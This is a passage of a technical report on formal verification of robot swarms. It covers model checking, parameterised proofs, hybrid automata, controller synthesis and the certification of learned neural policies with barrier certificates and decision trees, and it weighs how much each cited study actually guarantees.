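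| The swarm has fewer than one collision in 10 million hours | Proof, with measurements to support its assumptions | Neither is enough alone. |

The last claim is still hard to establish, even with a proof. The proof of the nine-metre braking rule assumes a delay of at most 0.2 seconds. If the delay is longer in one encounter in 10,000, the guarantee does not cover those encounters, and some may end in a collision. The team therefore still needs statistical evidence about the delay, but this is much easier to collect than evidence about collisions. Engineers can measure one drone's delay thousands of times a day, and each measurement shows how close the drone came to the limit. If every measured delay is below 0.05 seconds with the radio channel as crowded as it will be in service, they have a wide margin.

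## Proving that a hand-written controller is correct

The proof of the nine-metre braking rule takes a few lines of arithmetic, because only two robots matter at a time and each does one thing. Most controllers switch between several tasks, and a fault may appear only after several robots have switched in a particular order. Engineers can use a program to check every order, or look for a single proof that covers them all.

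### A foraging swarm under model checking

Foraging is a standard test problem for swarms. Robots leave a nest, search for items, bring them back and rest. In the small version below, each robot is in one of four states, and the nest entrance has room for only one robot.

| State | Possible next states and their probabilities |
|---|---|
| Searching | Grabbing (0.2), still searching (0.8) |
| Grabbing | Entering (0.8), searching again after losing the item (0.1), still grabbing (0.1) |
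| Entering the nest | Resting (1) |
| Resting | Searching (1) |

The safety property is that two robots are never in the entrance together, written `G (entering ≤ 1)`. Suppose two robots both start by searching. A model checker lists every combination of states they could be in one step later, then every combination that could follow each of those, and continues until no new ones appear. Each robot has four states, so there are only 4 × 4 = 16 combinations. In the second step the checker reaches the combination where both are entering, and it prints the path that led there: both searching, both grabbing, both entering. This path is a counterexample, which engineers can replay in a simulator.

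A probabilistic model checker can also calculate how likely the clash is. Both robots find an item in the first step with probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, and both then pick it up with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. The chance of a clash in the second step is therefore 0.04 × 0.64, or about 2.6 per cent. Including the next three steps raises the chance to about 7.1 per cent, and in a mission with no time limit a clash is certain.

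Every extra robot multiplies the number of combinations by four. Twenty robots have 4²⁰, or about 1.1 trillion, which is too many to list. But the robots are identical and the property depends only on how many are in the entrance, so the program can record just the number of robots in each state. Every arrangement with twelve robots searching, five grabbing, one entering and two resting then counts as the same combination. This leaves twenty robots with (23 × 22 × 21) / (3 × 2 × 1) = 1,771 combinations. A hundred robots have about 177,000 combinations of counts, compared with 1.6 × 10⁶⁰ combinations of individual states.

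This method, counting abstraction, gives the same answer as the full model if the robots are identical and each robot's chances depend only on the counts. But the counts don't include positions, so they can't show whether two searching robots will collide in the open or whether the swarm has split. The clash at the entrance appears only because the entrance has its own state. The model also gives every searching robot the same chance of finding an item. If real robots crowd around the nest and clear the ground there, the calculated figures will be wrong.

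Counts also don't record which robot is which. Suppose the engineers fix the clash by numbering the robots and making them wait outside, with the lowest number going in first. A model that only counts robots can show that they enter one at a time and that items keep arriving, but not that robot 20 may wait until its battery is flat because a lower-numbered robot always turns up first. The engineers can look for this problem by following robot 20 individually and counting the other 19. With the extra waiting state, that gives 5 × 8,855 = 44,275 combinations, which is still easy to check.

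### The first foraging studies

This way of checking swarms goes back to Konur, Dixon and Fisher's *Formal Verification of Probabilistic Swarm Behaviours*. They used PRISM to analyse swarms of 100 to 500 foraging robots, based on a published robot model with five states and the same grabbing probabilities as above. At the time, PRISM could handle models with up to about 10¹⁰ states. Modelling just 20 four-state robots individually would have required about a hundred times as many.

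Tracking the exact number of robots in each state would also have produced too many cases to check, because the robots had timers. Each robot could spend up to 50 seconds in each of its five states, which gives 250 combinations of state and time, and there are nearly 10³⁰ ways to distribute even 20 robots among them. The team instead wrote equations for the expected number of robots moving from each state to the next, rounded to whole robots.

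The main question was whether the swarm would gain or lose energy. Each item brought in 250 units of energy, and each robot used 50 units per second of searching. In simulations, a swarm of 100 robots lost energy if the chance of finding an item was below 0.5 per step and gained energy if it was higher. Konur and colleagues then used PRISM to calculate the probability that the swarm would have at least its starting energy at all times after 2,000 seconds. They let the number of robots range from 100 to 500 and the chance of finding an item from 0 to 1, and the result was 0.59.

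The equations contain no chance events, so each combination of settings leads to a single outcome. The 0.59 therefore appears to be the share of settings in which the swarm succeeds. In this model, a swarm on rich ground would always succeed and one on poor ground would always fail, so 0.59 is not the chance of success for either.

The team verified that the average swarm described by their equations never fell below 1.9 million units of energy, from a start of 2 million, even as food became scarcer. An individual swarm could still fall below that level by chance. The model also left out collision avoidance, which takes time and energy.

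### One swarm at four levels

Abeywickrama and colleagues adapted this model for their cloakroom swarm and compared it with two simulators and with real robots. Their version has six states: searching, picking up a carrier, dropping it off, and an avoidance state for each. Unlike the original, their PRISM model takes its numbers from data recorded in the simulators.

The simpler simulator treats carriers as discs and assumes that robots detect every object correctly. The detailed one includes gravity, friction and sensor noise, and it runs the same code as the physical robots. The team checked about 55 properties, mostly about the fire exit, the number of stationary robots and how the robots divided their time. The swarm broke the fire-exit rule at every level, but how badly it did so varied between levels.

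| Level | Trials of 200 seconds | A robot in the red zone | More than one robot in the amber zone | One robot in the amber zone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM model built from the simple simulator | 1,000 | 14 of 200 steps | Not reported | Not reported |
| Detailed simulator | 10 | 46 seconds | 11 seconds | 31 seconds |
| Real robots | 5 | 73 seconds | 44 seconds | 80 seconds |

The real robots broke the amber limit for four times as long as the detailed simulator predicted, although both ran the same code. Some of the difference may be due to chance, since the robots wander at random and there were only 15 trials at these two levels. The team thought more trials might bring the averages closer, but could not check because physical tests were too expensive. The tracking cameras also lost sight of robots under carriers, and in the worst case recorded positions for only 79 per cent of the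 time.

PRISM examined every run of its model, but the model was an average of recorded trials. A dangerous event in one trial out of 1,000 could disappear in the average. The counterexample at the fire exit is still good evidence of a fault, because it reflects something the simulated robots did. If PRISM had found no violation, that result would have added little to the evidence from the simulations. An assessor should therefore check whether a model was built from the controller's rules, which cover behaviour nobody has yet seen, or from recordings.

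The work also revealed two problems the team had not planned to look for. The verification engineers noticed that robots in the simple simulator went straight from picking up a carrier to searching for the next, with no state for dropping it off, and the designers added one. PRISM showed that the simulated robots were avoiding obstacles more often than they were working, which could lead to livelock, in which robots keep moving but get nothing done.

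### Guarantees for any number of robots

Parameterised verification checks whether a property holds for every possible number of robots, so it can cover swarms whose size may change.

Kouvaros and Lomuscio (2015), in *A Counter Abstraction Technique for the Verification of Robot Swarms*, follow a few robots individually and record only which states contain at least one of the others, not how many each contains. In the foraging example, which has four states, this gives 2⁴ − 1 = 15 possibilities for the other robots, whether there are ten of them or ten thousand. Following two robots individually gives 4 × 4 × 15 = 240 combinations. If a property of those two robots holds in this small model, it holds for any two robots in every larger swarm.

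The simplification also allows behaviour that no real swarm could show. If the model records that some robots are searching but not how many, robots can leave that state one after another without ever running out. A failure in the small model may therefore be a false alarm, so engineers then look for a cut-off, a swarm size from which the answer no longer changes. If the cut-off is three, checking a swarm of three robots gives the answer for all larger swarms.

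Kouvaros and Lomuscio applied this method to the alpha algorithm, the rule for keeping robots in radio contact. Dixon and colleagues had found that three robots could lose contact, but larger swarms might still have stayed connected. Kouvaros and Lomuscio modelled robots on a grid of 5 by 5 squares whose edges wrap round, with a radio range of one square. They found a cut-off of three, so the rule fails for every swarm of three or more robots.

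In the counterexample, three robots start on the same square, and two go east while one goes west. After one step the lone robot is two squares from the others and out of range, so it turns round and heads east as well. Since all the robots move one square per step, it follows two squares behind them forever. Real robots don't move in perfect step, so a straggler might catch up or fall further behind. The result shows that the rule can't guarantee that the robots stay in contact, but not how often they would lose it.

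Finding the cut-off took about nine minutes, and checking three robots took another 15 seconds. The team also tried checking larger swarms directly. The program handled five robots, which had about 2.8 × 10³⁴ states, in just over three minutes because it stores large groups of states as compact formulas, but it ran out of time with seven. The model had no collision avoidance, which the team says its method can't yet handle.

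A cut-off doesn't always exist, as *Automatic Verification of Parameterised Interleaved Multi-Agent Systems* (2013) acknowledges, and the search for one may never end. No verification program could remove this problem entirely. In principle, a row of robots can act as a computer's memory, with each robot storing one symbol and exchanging messages with its neighbours, so a larger swarm provides more memory. Engineers could write rules under which two robots collide if and only if the computation finishes. Proving that swarms of every size avoid collisions would then mean proving that the computation never finishes, however much memory it gets. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no procedure can decide this for every program.

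The general problem is therefore undecidable, and this affects robots as well as abstract machines. Balabonski, Courtieu and colleagues (2021), in *Computer Aided Formal Design of Swarm Robotics Algorithms*, cite a proof that safety is undecidable for mobile robots when the number of robots is not fixed. Restricted problems can be much easier. *Finding Cut-Offs in Leaderless Rendez-Vous Protocols is Easy* (2020) reports that many questions become decidable when the robots are indistinguishable and only the number in each state matters. Kouvaros and Lomuscio (2015), in *Verifying Emergent Properties of Swarms*, give a procedure that always reaches an answer for one formal model of swarms.

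Another difficulty is that a probability bound covering every swarm size may be too loose to use. In *A Counter Abstraction Technique for Verifying Properties of Probabilistic Swarm Systems*, Lomuscio and Pirovano modelled robots that move along a track and should stop between positions 19 and 21. Some robots have a position sensor whose error is equally likely to be −2, −1, 0, 1 or 2 units. These robots stop when the sensor reads 20 or more, and they signal the robots without sensors to stop too.

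At position 18, each robot with a sensor has a 20 per cent chance of reading 20 and stopping everyone too early. With seven such robots, the chance of an early signal is 1 − 0.8⁷, or 79 per cent. This chance approaches 1 as more are added, so the bound for swarms of any size is 1, which is correct but gives an operator no information about a swarm of three. The result does reveal a design fault, since each extra sensor makes the swarm less reliable. The program may also fail to return an answer. Even a fixed swarm with seven such robots had 15.7 million states and took about 16 minutes to build and check.

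### Machine-checked proofs

In a proof assistant, a person builds a proof step by step, and the program accepts only steps that follow logically. The proof can leave the number of robots as a variable, *n*, and let the robots move in continuous space instead of on a grid. Pactole is a library of definitions for proofs about mobile robots in the proof assistant Coq.

Balabonski and colleagues used Pactole to design a rescue swarm. A rescue team walks away from its base, one drone follows it, and other drones form a chain that relays messages back. The chain must never break, and no two drones may ever be in the same place.

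The team discovered that its first design was too simple when it tried to prove the design correct. A drone in the middle of the chain might see only its two neighbours and couldn't tell which one led to the base, so the designers gave the drones visible numbers in order of launch. When the rescuers walk back, the chain has to shorten, so some drones must leave it. A drone following one of these could lose the chain, so the designers added a warning light that comes on before a drone withdraws.

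To prove that drones cannot collide, let *D* be the furthest a drone can travel in one cycle of looking, computing and moving. Two drones that finish a cycle in the same place must have started it at most 2*D* apart. At that distance the higher-numbered drone stays where it is, so the other can reach it only if they started at most *D* apart. But a drone that finds a lower-numbered one within *D* has to withdraw, so the two cannot collide. The proof holds for any number of drones because each pair follows the same rule.

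The complete proof took about 10,500 lines, plus roughly 1,060 lines of definitions and requirements. It also established that the drones must be able to see further than 7*D*, a limit that engineers can use. At 5 metres per second, that means more than 35 metres with a one-second cycle, or more than 7 metres with a 0.2-second cycle.

The theorem's stated assumptions are that all the drones look, compute and move at the same time, finish every move they start and measure their neighbours' positions exactly, and that the base never runs out of spare drones. The definition of a collision deserves more attention, because the theorem rules out only two drones being at exactly the same point at the end of a cycle. It does not rule out two drones touching rotors or hitting each other halfway through a move.

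The model also removes drones that withdraw, although a real drone has to climb or descend past the others. Before anyone relied on this theorem for real flights, engineers would have to replace "not at the same point" with a minimum distance, model the motion between cycles and extend the proof. An assessor's time is therefore better spent on the definitions than on the 10,500 lines.

### Proofs from each robot's point of view

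When robots must form a pattern, a proof can sometimes examine what one robot senses instead of what the whole swarm does. A robot that senses only whether each of the eight grid squares around it is occupied can be in 2⁸ = 256 situations, however many robots there are. With eight possible moves in each, there are 2,048 cases.

Engineers delete every move into an occupied square and every move that could separate the robot's neighbours from each other. They also delete all moves in situations that occur in the finished pattern, so that a robot in a suitable place stays there. In any other situation, the robot picks at random from the remaining moves. If only one robot moves at a time, the robots can't collide and the swarm can't split up, because no single remaining move can cause either.

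Proving that the pattern will eventually form is harder. The swarm can freeze in a wrong pattern in which each robot detects nothing wrong around it, or it can shuffle endlessly between a few patterns. Checks on the 256 situations can rule out endless shuffling, but they also reject some rules that work. To rule out freezing, engineers still have to search through whole patterns, though only those made up of situations in which robots stay put.

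The robots need a shared sense of north and reliable detection of their neighbours. In practice they also have to notice when a neighbour is moving and wait for it. If two neighbours start at the same instant, the safety proof no longer applies. The proof that the pattern eventually forms puts no limit on how long it takes, and random shuffling may take longer than the batteries last.

### Continuous motion

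Models based on grids and counts leave out speed and braking distance. A hybrid automaton includes them by combining modes, such as "driving" and "braking", with equations for quantities that change continuously. Engineers then calculate the reachable set, which contains every state a robot could occupy within a given time, allowing for uncertainty.

Suppose one robot starts between 0 and 0.1 metres along a corridor and drives at 0.9 to 1.1 metres per second. A second robot starts at 3 metres and drives in the same direction, within the same speed range. After 10 seconds the first is between 9 and 11.1 metres along and the second is between 12 and 14, so they can't have touched. The two ranges meet after 14.5 seconds, and from then on the calculation can't exclude a collision. In more complicated cases, programs replace the reachable set with a simpler shape that contains it, so a result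 of "safe" remains valid but a warning may be false.

*Robot Swarms as Hybrid Systems* (Schupp, Leofante and colleagues, 2022) applies this to robots that synchronize their flashes. Each robot has a clock that runs from 0 to 1. When the clock reaches 1, the robot flashes its light and the clock restarts at 0. A robot that sees a flash multiplies its clock by a fixed factor, such as 1.3, and restarts it if the result is 1 or more. For example, a clock at 0.8 jumps to 1.04 and restarts, which puts that robot in step with the one that flashed. The whole group ends up flashing together, although no rule requires it to.

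The choice of model greatly affected how much computation the proof needed. For eight robots, one description of the rules produced 58,728 transitions between states, while a more compact description of the same behaviour produced 1,032. Every early version still exceeded the two-minute limit by the time it reached eight robots. After further improvements, the team proved in just under four minutes that 280 robots would synchronise.

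The 280-robot proof started every clock at an exact value. When each clock could start anywhere within a range of one hundredth of a cycle, the proof worked for two robots, but the program could not finish it for three within a minute. If the ranges overlap, the order of the flashes is uncertain, and the program has to work through every possible order. Three robots can flash in six orders, and the order becomes uncertain again in later rounds.

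Exact starting values cause little of this branching, so the result for 280 robots is not much stronger than one careful simulation. Real robots never start at exact values, so for safety purposes Schupp and colleagues reached only two robots on this problem. That may still be enough for a rule about how pairs of robots pass each other.

### Building the controller from the requirement

Engineers can use a program to construct a controller from the requirement, which is called synthesis, instead of writing one and then checking it. *Verifiable Control of Robotic Swarm from High-level Specifications* (Chen, Moarref and Kress-Gazit, 2018) gives an example with four regions, A to D, in which robots start in D and have to cross it to get anywhere else. The swarm must repeatedly occupy A and B at the same time, every robot must repeatedly visit C, and no robot may be in C while others are in A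 or B.

The program produced a plan with four stages. The swarm starts in D, splits between A and B, gathers in D again and moves to C. The plan then repeats. The program divided this plan into one for each of two groups and added points where the groups must wait for each other. Without these points, a fast group could enter C while a slow one was still in B. The groups can be any size, so the plan doesn't change when robots join.

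A second layer turns the plan into movement. It changes each robot's velocity as little as possible while keeping every pair a safe distance apart. For 20 robots, this means meeting 190 conditions at once, one for each pair. Robots can still block each other and come to a stop. Chen and colleagues added detour planning, which makes such deadlocks less likely but does not rule them out. The physical robots therefore have a proof of safety, but the guarantee that every robot will keep reaching C holds only if none gets stuck on the way.

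*Automatic Control Synthesis for Swarm Robots from Formation and Location-based High-level Specifications*, a later study by Chen, Wang and colleagues, added formations, such as a triangle in one region and a diamond around a target in another. Their program found a six-stage plan in 0.655 seconds, and they demonstrated the approach on 20 ground robots. In the worst case, planning time grows exponentially with the number of conditions in the requirement.

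The method assumes that the map and every robot's position are known, and that robots can move in any direction without turning first. The physical robots had to turn before moving sideways, so the team increased the safety distance. A central computer assigned the robots to groups, which makes this system a planned fleet rather than a true swarm.

Forgetting a requirement is more dangerous with synthesis, because no programmer is there to notice that a plan leaving every robot in D is useless.

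### Choosing a method

*Revisiting Formal Methods for Autonomous Robots* (Azaiez, Anisi and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 181 papers on autonomous robots of all kinds. Model checking appeared in 130 of them, theorem proving in 18 and controller synthesis in 15. The survey links the recent growth of theorem proving to a remaining inherent limit of model checking, the explosion in the number of states. Since the methods have different weaknesses, it often makes sense to use more than one, as 31 of the papers did.

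| Method | Choose it when | What to check on the real robots |
|---|---|---|
| Model checking of individual robots | A few robots follow rules that depend on the order of events | Whether delays stay within those the model allows |
| Counting abstraction | Only the number of robots in each state matters | Whether the robots spread out evenly |
| Parameterised verification | Operators will add or remove robots | Whether every movement has an equivalent in the model |
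| Machine-checked proof | One rule will run in many swarms for years | Whether sensing and timing are as exact as the proof assumes |
| Local proof | Robots form a pattern using only nearby neighbours | Whether two neighbours ever move at once |
| Hybrid automaton | Speed or braking decides whether a small group is safe | Whether measured speeds stay within the assumed ranges |
| Synthesis | The map is fixed and nobody has written the controller yet | Whether positions are accurate and robots get stuck |

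For the foraging swarm, engineers could use counting to see how many robots queue at the nest, and a hybrid automaton to check that two robots arriving together can stop in time. They should start trying to prove the controller correct during design, because adding a warning light or a waiting rule to make a proof possible is much cheaper before the robots are built.

Building the model takes additional effort. *Probabilistic modelling and safety assurance of an agriculture robot providing light-treatment* (2025) reduces this effort by generating the PRISM model automatically from the robot's design. The study covers a single robot, and it still reports difficulty representing a person and a robot acting independently when the model has one shared clock. *Modelling and Model-Checking a ROS2 Multi-Robot System using Timed Rebeca* (2025) applies model checking to several robots running on ROS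 2.

Outdoors, radio communication, rather than computing power, may limit the size of a verified swarm. When Phillips and colleagues ran formal checks on board their drones in 2026, the bottleneck was unreliable radio and delayed broadcasts, so a faster model checker would not have helped.

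## Certifying a learned policy

The proofs so far have concerned rules that someone wrote and can read. A trained policy is a neural network, with no "searching" or "resting" state to list and no line of code that tells a robot to brake. It takes in numbers such as the positions and speeds of nearby robots, passes them through layers of small units and returns an action. Each unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs. In the most common design, it outputs that sum if it is positive and zero otherwise.

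A unit of this kind is either on or off. As long as no unit switches, the network's output is a linear function of its input, which is easy to check. But 40 units can be on or off in 2⁴⁰ combinations, about 1.1 trillion. Two robots that react to each other run two such networks, which makes 2⁸⁰ combinations, or more than 10²⁴. Most of these combinations never occur, but a verifier (a program that checks a network against a requirement) has to rule them out. Verification is NP-hard, and the worst-case running time of every known exact method grows exponentially with network size.

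Movement also makes certification harder because each action changes what the robots sense next. Checking a requirement for a whole flight therefore means accounting for hundreds of successive runs of the same networks. Researchers have tried to reduce this work by checking one instant, two robots or a few steps at a time, or by checking a simpler copy of the network.

### Barrier certificates

Engineers don't have to follow the robots through a whole flight if they can find a barrier certificate. This is a function *h* of the robots' positions and velocities that meets three conditions:

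1. *h* is zero or positive in every state in which the robots may start.
2. *h* is negative in every unsafe state, such as two robots closer than the minimum distance.
3. Wherever *h* is zero or positive, the controller keeps its rate of change at or above −*αh*, where *α* is a positive constant.

The third condition lets *h* fall quickly when it is large, only slowly when it is small, and not at all at zero. If *h* starts at zero or above, it therefore never becomes negative. Since *h* is negative in every collision, the swarm never collides.

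Suppose two robots approach head-on at 3 metres per second each. Each can brake at 2 metres per second squared, and they must stay 0.5 metres apart. Each needs 3²/(2 × 2) = 2.25 metres to stop, so together they need 4.5, and they must start braking by the time they are 5.0 metres apart. Zhang, So and colleagues (2024), in *GCBF+*, tested a formula that gives the same answer. For a head-on approach it is

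*h* = √(4*a*(*d* − *D*)) − *c*

where *a* is each robot's braking rate, *d* the distance between them, *D* the minimum distance and *c* the speed at which the gap is closing. The square root is the highest closing speed from which the robots can still stop in time.

| Distance | *h* at a closing speed of 6 m/s | Situation |
|---|---|---|
| 10 m | √76 − 6 = 2.7 | The robots have room to spare. |
| 6 m | √44 − 6 = 0.6 | They will soon have to brake. |
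| 5 m | √36 − 6 = 0 | Both must brake fully now. |
| 4 m | √28 − 6 = −0.7 | They haven't collided but can't stop in time. |

If both robots brake fully when they are 5 metres apart, the square root and the closing speed both shrink by 4 every second, so *h* stays at zero until the robots stop half a metre apart.

The parameter *α* determines how early the robots start to slow down. With *α* = 10 they begin at 5.6 metres, with *α* = 1 at 10.1 metres, and with *α* = 0.1 at almost 45 metres. All three settings are safe, but robots that slow down for anything within 45 metres will be too slow to do much work in a warehouse.

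### One certificate for a swarm of any size

The formula suits two robots with simple motion. Nobody has a systematic way to write such a function by hand for many robots with limited motors, so Zhang, So and colleagues trained one neural network as *h* and another as the policy. They call the function a graph control barrier function because it treats the robots as points in a graph and links each robot to those within its sensing range.

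Every robot evaluates the same function on its own neighbourhood. The network gives each neighbour a weight that must fade to zero at the edge of the sensing range. Otherwise, *h* could jump from positive to negative when a new robot came into range, and a limit on how fast *h* changes would be useless.

The team proved that a single valid function of this kind keeps a swarm of any size safe. Only a limited number of robots can be within sensing range of each other without colliding, so a function that works for the most crowded possible neighbourhood works for every neighbourhood. The swarm is safe if every neighbourhood is safe, and *Deep Equivariant Multi-Agent Control Barrier Functions* (2025) also builds its certificates by dividing the swarm into neighbourhoods.

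In training, eight simulated robots moved among eight obstacles. The program ran the current policy forward, usually for 32 steps, and labelled a state safe if no collision followed. It labelled collisions unsafe and left the remaining states unlabelled, because a robot that hasn't hit anything yet may already be moving too fast to stop. The program then adjusted both networks to reduce violations of the barrier conditions. This took about three hours on a desktop computer, and the finished policy needs 1.5 megabytes of memory.

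The team tested the policy with up to 1,024 robots without retraining it. In spaces with up to 128 obstacles, more than 98 per cent of the robots reached their goals without a collision. With over 1,000 robots in a much smaller space and several kinds of motion, more than 80 per cent avoided collisions. This was better than the competing methods, but about 200 of 1,024 robots could still collide.

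In the laboratory, six small drones swapped places across a circle 32 times without colliding. This result is encouraging but consistent with a collision in up to about 9 per cent of such swaps. A laptop calculated the drones' movements from positions supplied by fixed base stations, so the trials didn't test whether the drones could avoid collisions using their own sensors.

The theorem applies only if the learned function meets the barrier conditions in every possible state, but training checks only a sample of states. Suppose the function is wrong in one state out of every million. A set of 100,000 random samples has about a 90 per cent chance of missing all the wrong ones, in which case training would show no errors. A learned certificate is therefore only a candidate until someone verifies it. Zhang, So and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't verified theirs and that doing so may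 be impossible for networks like the ones they use. A survey by Garg and colleagues, who include several of the same researchers, rated learned certificates as offering guarantees in theory but not in practice.

### Retraining on counterexamples

When a verifier finds an error in a candidate certificate, it returns a counterexample, a state in which the network gives the wrong answer. Engineers can add these states to the training data, retrain the network and check it again. *Learning Verified Safe Neural Network Controllers for Multi-Agent Path Finding* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) applied this method to simulated drones that had to fly into formations such as letters without hitting each other or obstacles.

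The safety measure was the average share of time a drone spent outside a danger zone around obstacles and other drones. With 32 drones, the figure was 99 per cent with retraining and 90 or 91 per cent without it, depending on the map. The drones took almost the same time to reach their destinations either way, so the extra safety didn't come from moving more slowly.

Some of the improvement could have come from more training, so the team also retrained the network on errors found by random sampling. After five rounds at the same setting, safety reached 99.5 per cent with the verifier's counterexamples and 96.2 per cent with the randomly sampled errors. The verifier's counterexamples seem to have been more useful for training. In a separate set of 20 simulated outdoor flights with ten drones, there were no collisions.

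The paper's title calls the controllers "verified safe", but the verification had two large gaps. The original barrier network was too complicated for the verifier, so the team trained a smaller copy with two layers of 64 and 32 units and checked that instead. The best copy scored 0.69 out of 1 for agreement with the original on which states broke the safety conditions. If misses and false alarms were equally common, it missed about three in ten of the original's violations.

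The second gap would remain even if the copy were perfect. The verifier checked that *h* was positive in safe and starting states and negative in dangerous ones. It did not check the third barrier condition, that the controller stops *h* from falling below zero. In the head-on case, *h* could be the distance between the robots minus 0.5 metres. This has the right sign everywhere, yet two robots 1 metre apart and closing at 6 metres per second have a positive *h* and are about to crash. Passing the checks therefore doesn't show that the drones will stay on the safe side of the boundary. The team acknowledges that copying the network may weaken the guarantee, and reports no computing time for the verifier.

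Zhou, Wu and Yang (2026), in *Neural Cooperative Reach-While-Avoid Certificates for Interconnected Systems*, also retrain on counterexamples, but they include the condition on how *h* changes and allow for errors in the model of the robots' motion. They add a second certificate, a Lyapunov function, which keeps falling until a robot reaches its goal, so the two certificates together cover safety and liveness. They verify a small system and reuse its neural networks in larger systems built from the same local structures. They have tested the method only in simulations of robot groups and lines of vehicles, so nobody yet knows how well the assumptions hold on hardware.

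Verification tools are also developing quickly. *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (2025) addresses how large a network a verifier can handle. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) is a tutorial on using one of the leading verifiers for control problems.

### Reachable sets for pairs of robots

Engineers can also analyze the policy directly, without a certificate, for example by calculating the robots' reachable sets and checking whether any two overlap. This check often gives false alarms for policies that avoid collisions. If a robot may pass an obstacle on the left or the right, a simple shape that contains both paths also contains the obstacle.

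*Collision Avoidance Verification of Multiagent Systems with Learned Policies* (Dong, Omidshafiei and Everett, 2024) works backwards from collisions. It calculates which relative positions of two robots could lead to a collision in one step under both robots' policies. If all of those positions are already collisions, robots that start apart can never collide, however long they run, because the same argument applies at every step.

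The calculation treats the networks' on and off units exactly, but it encloses the dangerous positions in a polygon that may be slightly too large, so it can flag a safe position as dangerous but never the reverse. The guarantee also allows for errors in the robots' measured positions, up to a limit the engineers set.

In the main test, two networks learned from a million examples to imitate a well-known method for avoiding collisions, and they matched it closely. The pair failed verification, which took about 11 seconds. The robots' goals made their paths cross, and the policies could steer them into each other from positions on one side. Simulations confirmed that some of these positions led to collisions. A fault like this is easy to miss when the average training error is small, because dangerous positions make up only a small share of the examples.

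Dong and colleagues cover more robots by checking each pair separately and allowing the others to be anywhere. With ten robots, each pair took about 320 seconds, so checking all 45 pairs would take about four hours in sequence, or just over five minutes on enough computers to check them all at once. The calculation is therefore practical, but this test provides little evidence about collision avoidance, because the team hadn't trained the ten robots to avoid each other.

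Unlike the controllers in a typical swarm, each network receives the positions of all the robots, so adding a robot means training and verifying new networks. In the two-robot test, each network had also learned to reach one fixed goal, and the result doesn't apply to other destinations. The method therefore suits a few robots that repeat the same routes better than a swarm that spreads out over new ground.

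### Checking a few steps exactly

Some policies have a memory, so a robot can use what it sensed earlier. In *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents*, Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti (2025) verify groups of such robots by bounded model checking, which examines every possible behaviour up to a fixed number of steps. They make one copy of the networks for each step, connect each copy to the next, and search for any starting state from which the robots would break the requirement.

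Their program first makes a quick estimate, which tracks only the lowest and highest value each unit could have. This estimate can become very loose: in a small example, the calculated range grew to between 0 and 3 after three steps, although the true output was always 0. The program then uses the ranges to rule out some combinations of units being on or off, and solves the rest exactly. For a simulated moon lander, a ten-step check took between 6.5 and 9.5 minutes, three to four times faster than with the exact method alone.

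The multi-robot tests covered up to nine steps, with two or four robots that could start anywhere in a square. The time needed grew almost exponentially with the number of steps. The requirements concerned whether the first robot reached a landmark and stayed there or kept returning. No requirement covered collisions, although the robots' training task included avoiding them.

If a robot makes ten decisions a second, nine steps cover only 0.9 seconds. A robot in the head-on example needs 1.5 seconds to stop, so a nine-step check would end while both robots were still braking.

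Hosseini and colleagues proved that the problem without a time limit is undecidable in general, but their program can sometimes solve it. It looks for a set of states that includes every starting state and the system never leaves. If the whole set is safe, the robots are safe forever, as with a barrier certificate. The program found such a set for a single cart that balances a pole, and proved within 12 seconds that the pole would never tip past the chosen angle. The team didn't report a similar result for a group.

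### Verifying a decision tree instead

The methods in the previous section work on rules with a limited number of cases, so engineers can try to turn a neural policy into such rules. One option is a decision tree, a chain of yes-or-no questions that ends in an action. A question might be whether the nearest target is less than four squares away. In *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, Farooq and Iqbal (2026) trained trees to copy a drone policy's decisions and then checked the trees with PRISM, the program used in the foraging and cloakroom studies.

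The simulated drones search for three targets on a grid of 20 by 20 squares. They choose among five actions and send each other one of 128 messages, whose meanings they developed in training. The policy finds all the targets in about 74 per cent of missions. Farooq and Iqbal recorded 100,000 of its decisions and fitted a decision tree for each drone, each with about 1,800 tests. The trees chose the same action as the policy in 97.9 per cent of new decisions, but in only 78.2 per cent when they used just the drones' raw sensor readings. Much of this agreement therefore came from choosing useful quantities to test, such as distances and the number of neighbours.

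Even with trees, five drones have too many joint states to check, so Farooq and Iqbal calculated the probability of a collision for each pair and added the results. The sum can't be lower than the probability that at least one pair collides, as long as the figures for the pairs are right.

| Drones | Decisions on which tree and network agree | Calculated chance of a collision per mission | Computing time |
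|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 98.2% | 0.12% | 18 minutes |
| 5 | 97.9% | 0.3% | 52 minutes |
| 7 | 96.8% | 0.41% | 3 hours 46 minutes |

All three results are below the chosen limit of 1 per cent. The limit is lenient, though, since even 0.3 per cent is about one collision in every 330 missions. A collision here means two drones in the same square at the end of a step, so drones that swap squares and fly through each other don't count. With five drones, the trees met 16 of 18 requirements, including all five about safety. They didn't find all the targets in time as often as required, and they didn't divide up the work enough.

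To decide whether a result about the trees also holds for the networks, engineers can first assume that every disagreement between a tree and its network could cause a collision. A mission lasts up to 200 steps, and a tree disagrees with its network on 2.1 per cent of decisions, or about four per drone in each mission. The upper bound on the collision probability would then be 0.003 + 200 × 0.021, or about 4.2. Farooq and Iqbal acknowledge that this bound is uninformative, since no probability can exceed 1. To keep it below their 1 per cent limit, tree and network would have to agree on more than 99.996 per cent of decisions.

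They therefore tested the networks directly in 10,000 simulated missions with five drones. Drones controlled by the networks collided in 0.2 per cent of missions, compared with the 0.3 per cent calculated for the trees. The figures for finding all the targets were further apart, at 48.2 per cent for the networks and 43.8 per cent for the trees. Most disagreements between tree and network occurred when at least three other drones were in radio range. Only 7 per cent occurred when another drone was within two squares, which probably explains why the collision figures matched so well.

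The test evidence for the networks' collision rate is thus statistical, and engineers could have collected it without building any trees. The trees do let an assessor trace which questions lead to a near miss and PRISM recalculate the results for new starting positions. But only a swarm controlled by the trees themselves could rely on PRISM's calculation.

The calculation is an estimate even for the trees, because while PRISM checks one pair, the other drones follow average behaviour recorded in 1,000 simulated missions. Farooq and Iqbal put the possible error at 0.08 percentage points per pair, which adds up to 1.68 points for the 21 pairs among seven drones. That error alone exceeds the 1 per cent limit, although they write that the total stays well below it. They propose replacing the averages with ranges, which they expect would raise the five-drone figure from 0.3 to about 0.8 per cent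 and make the limit more trustworthy.

### Where all these guarantees can fail

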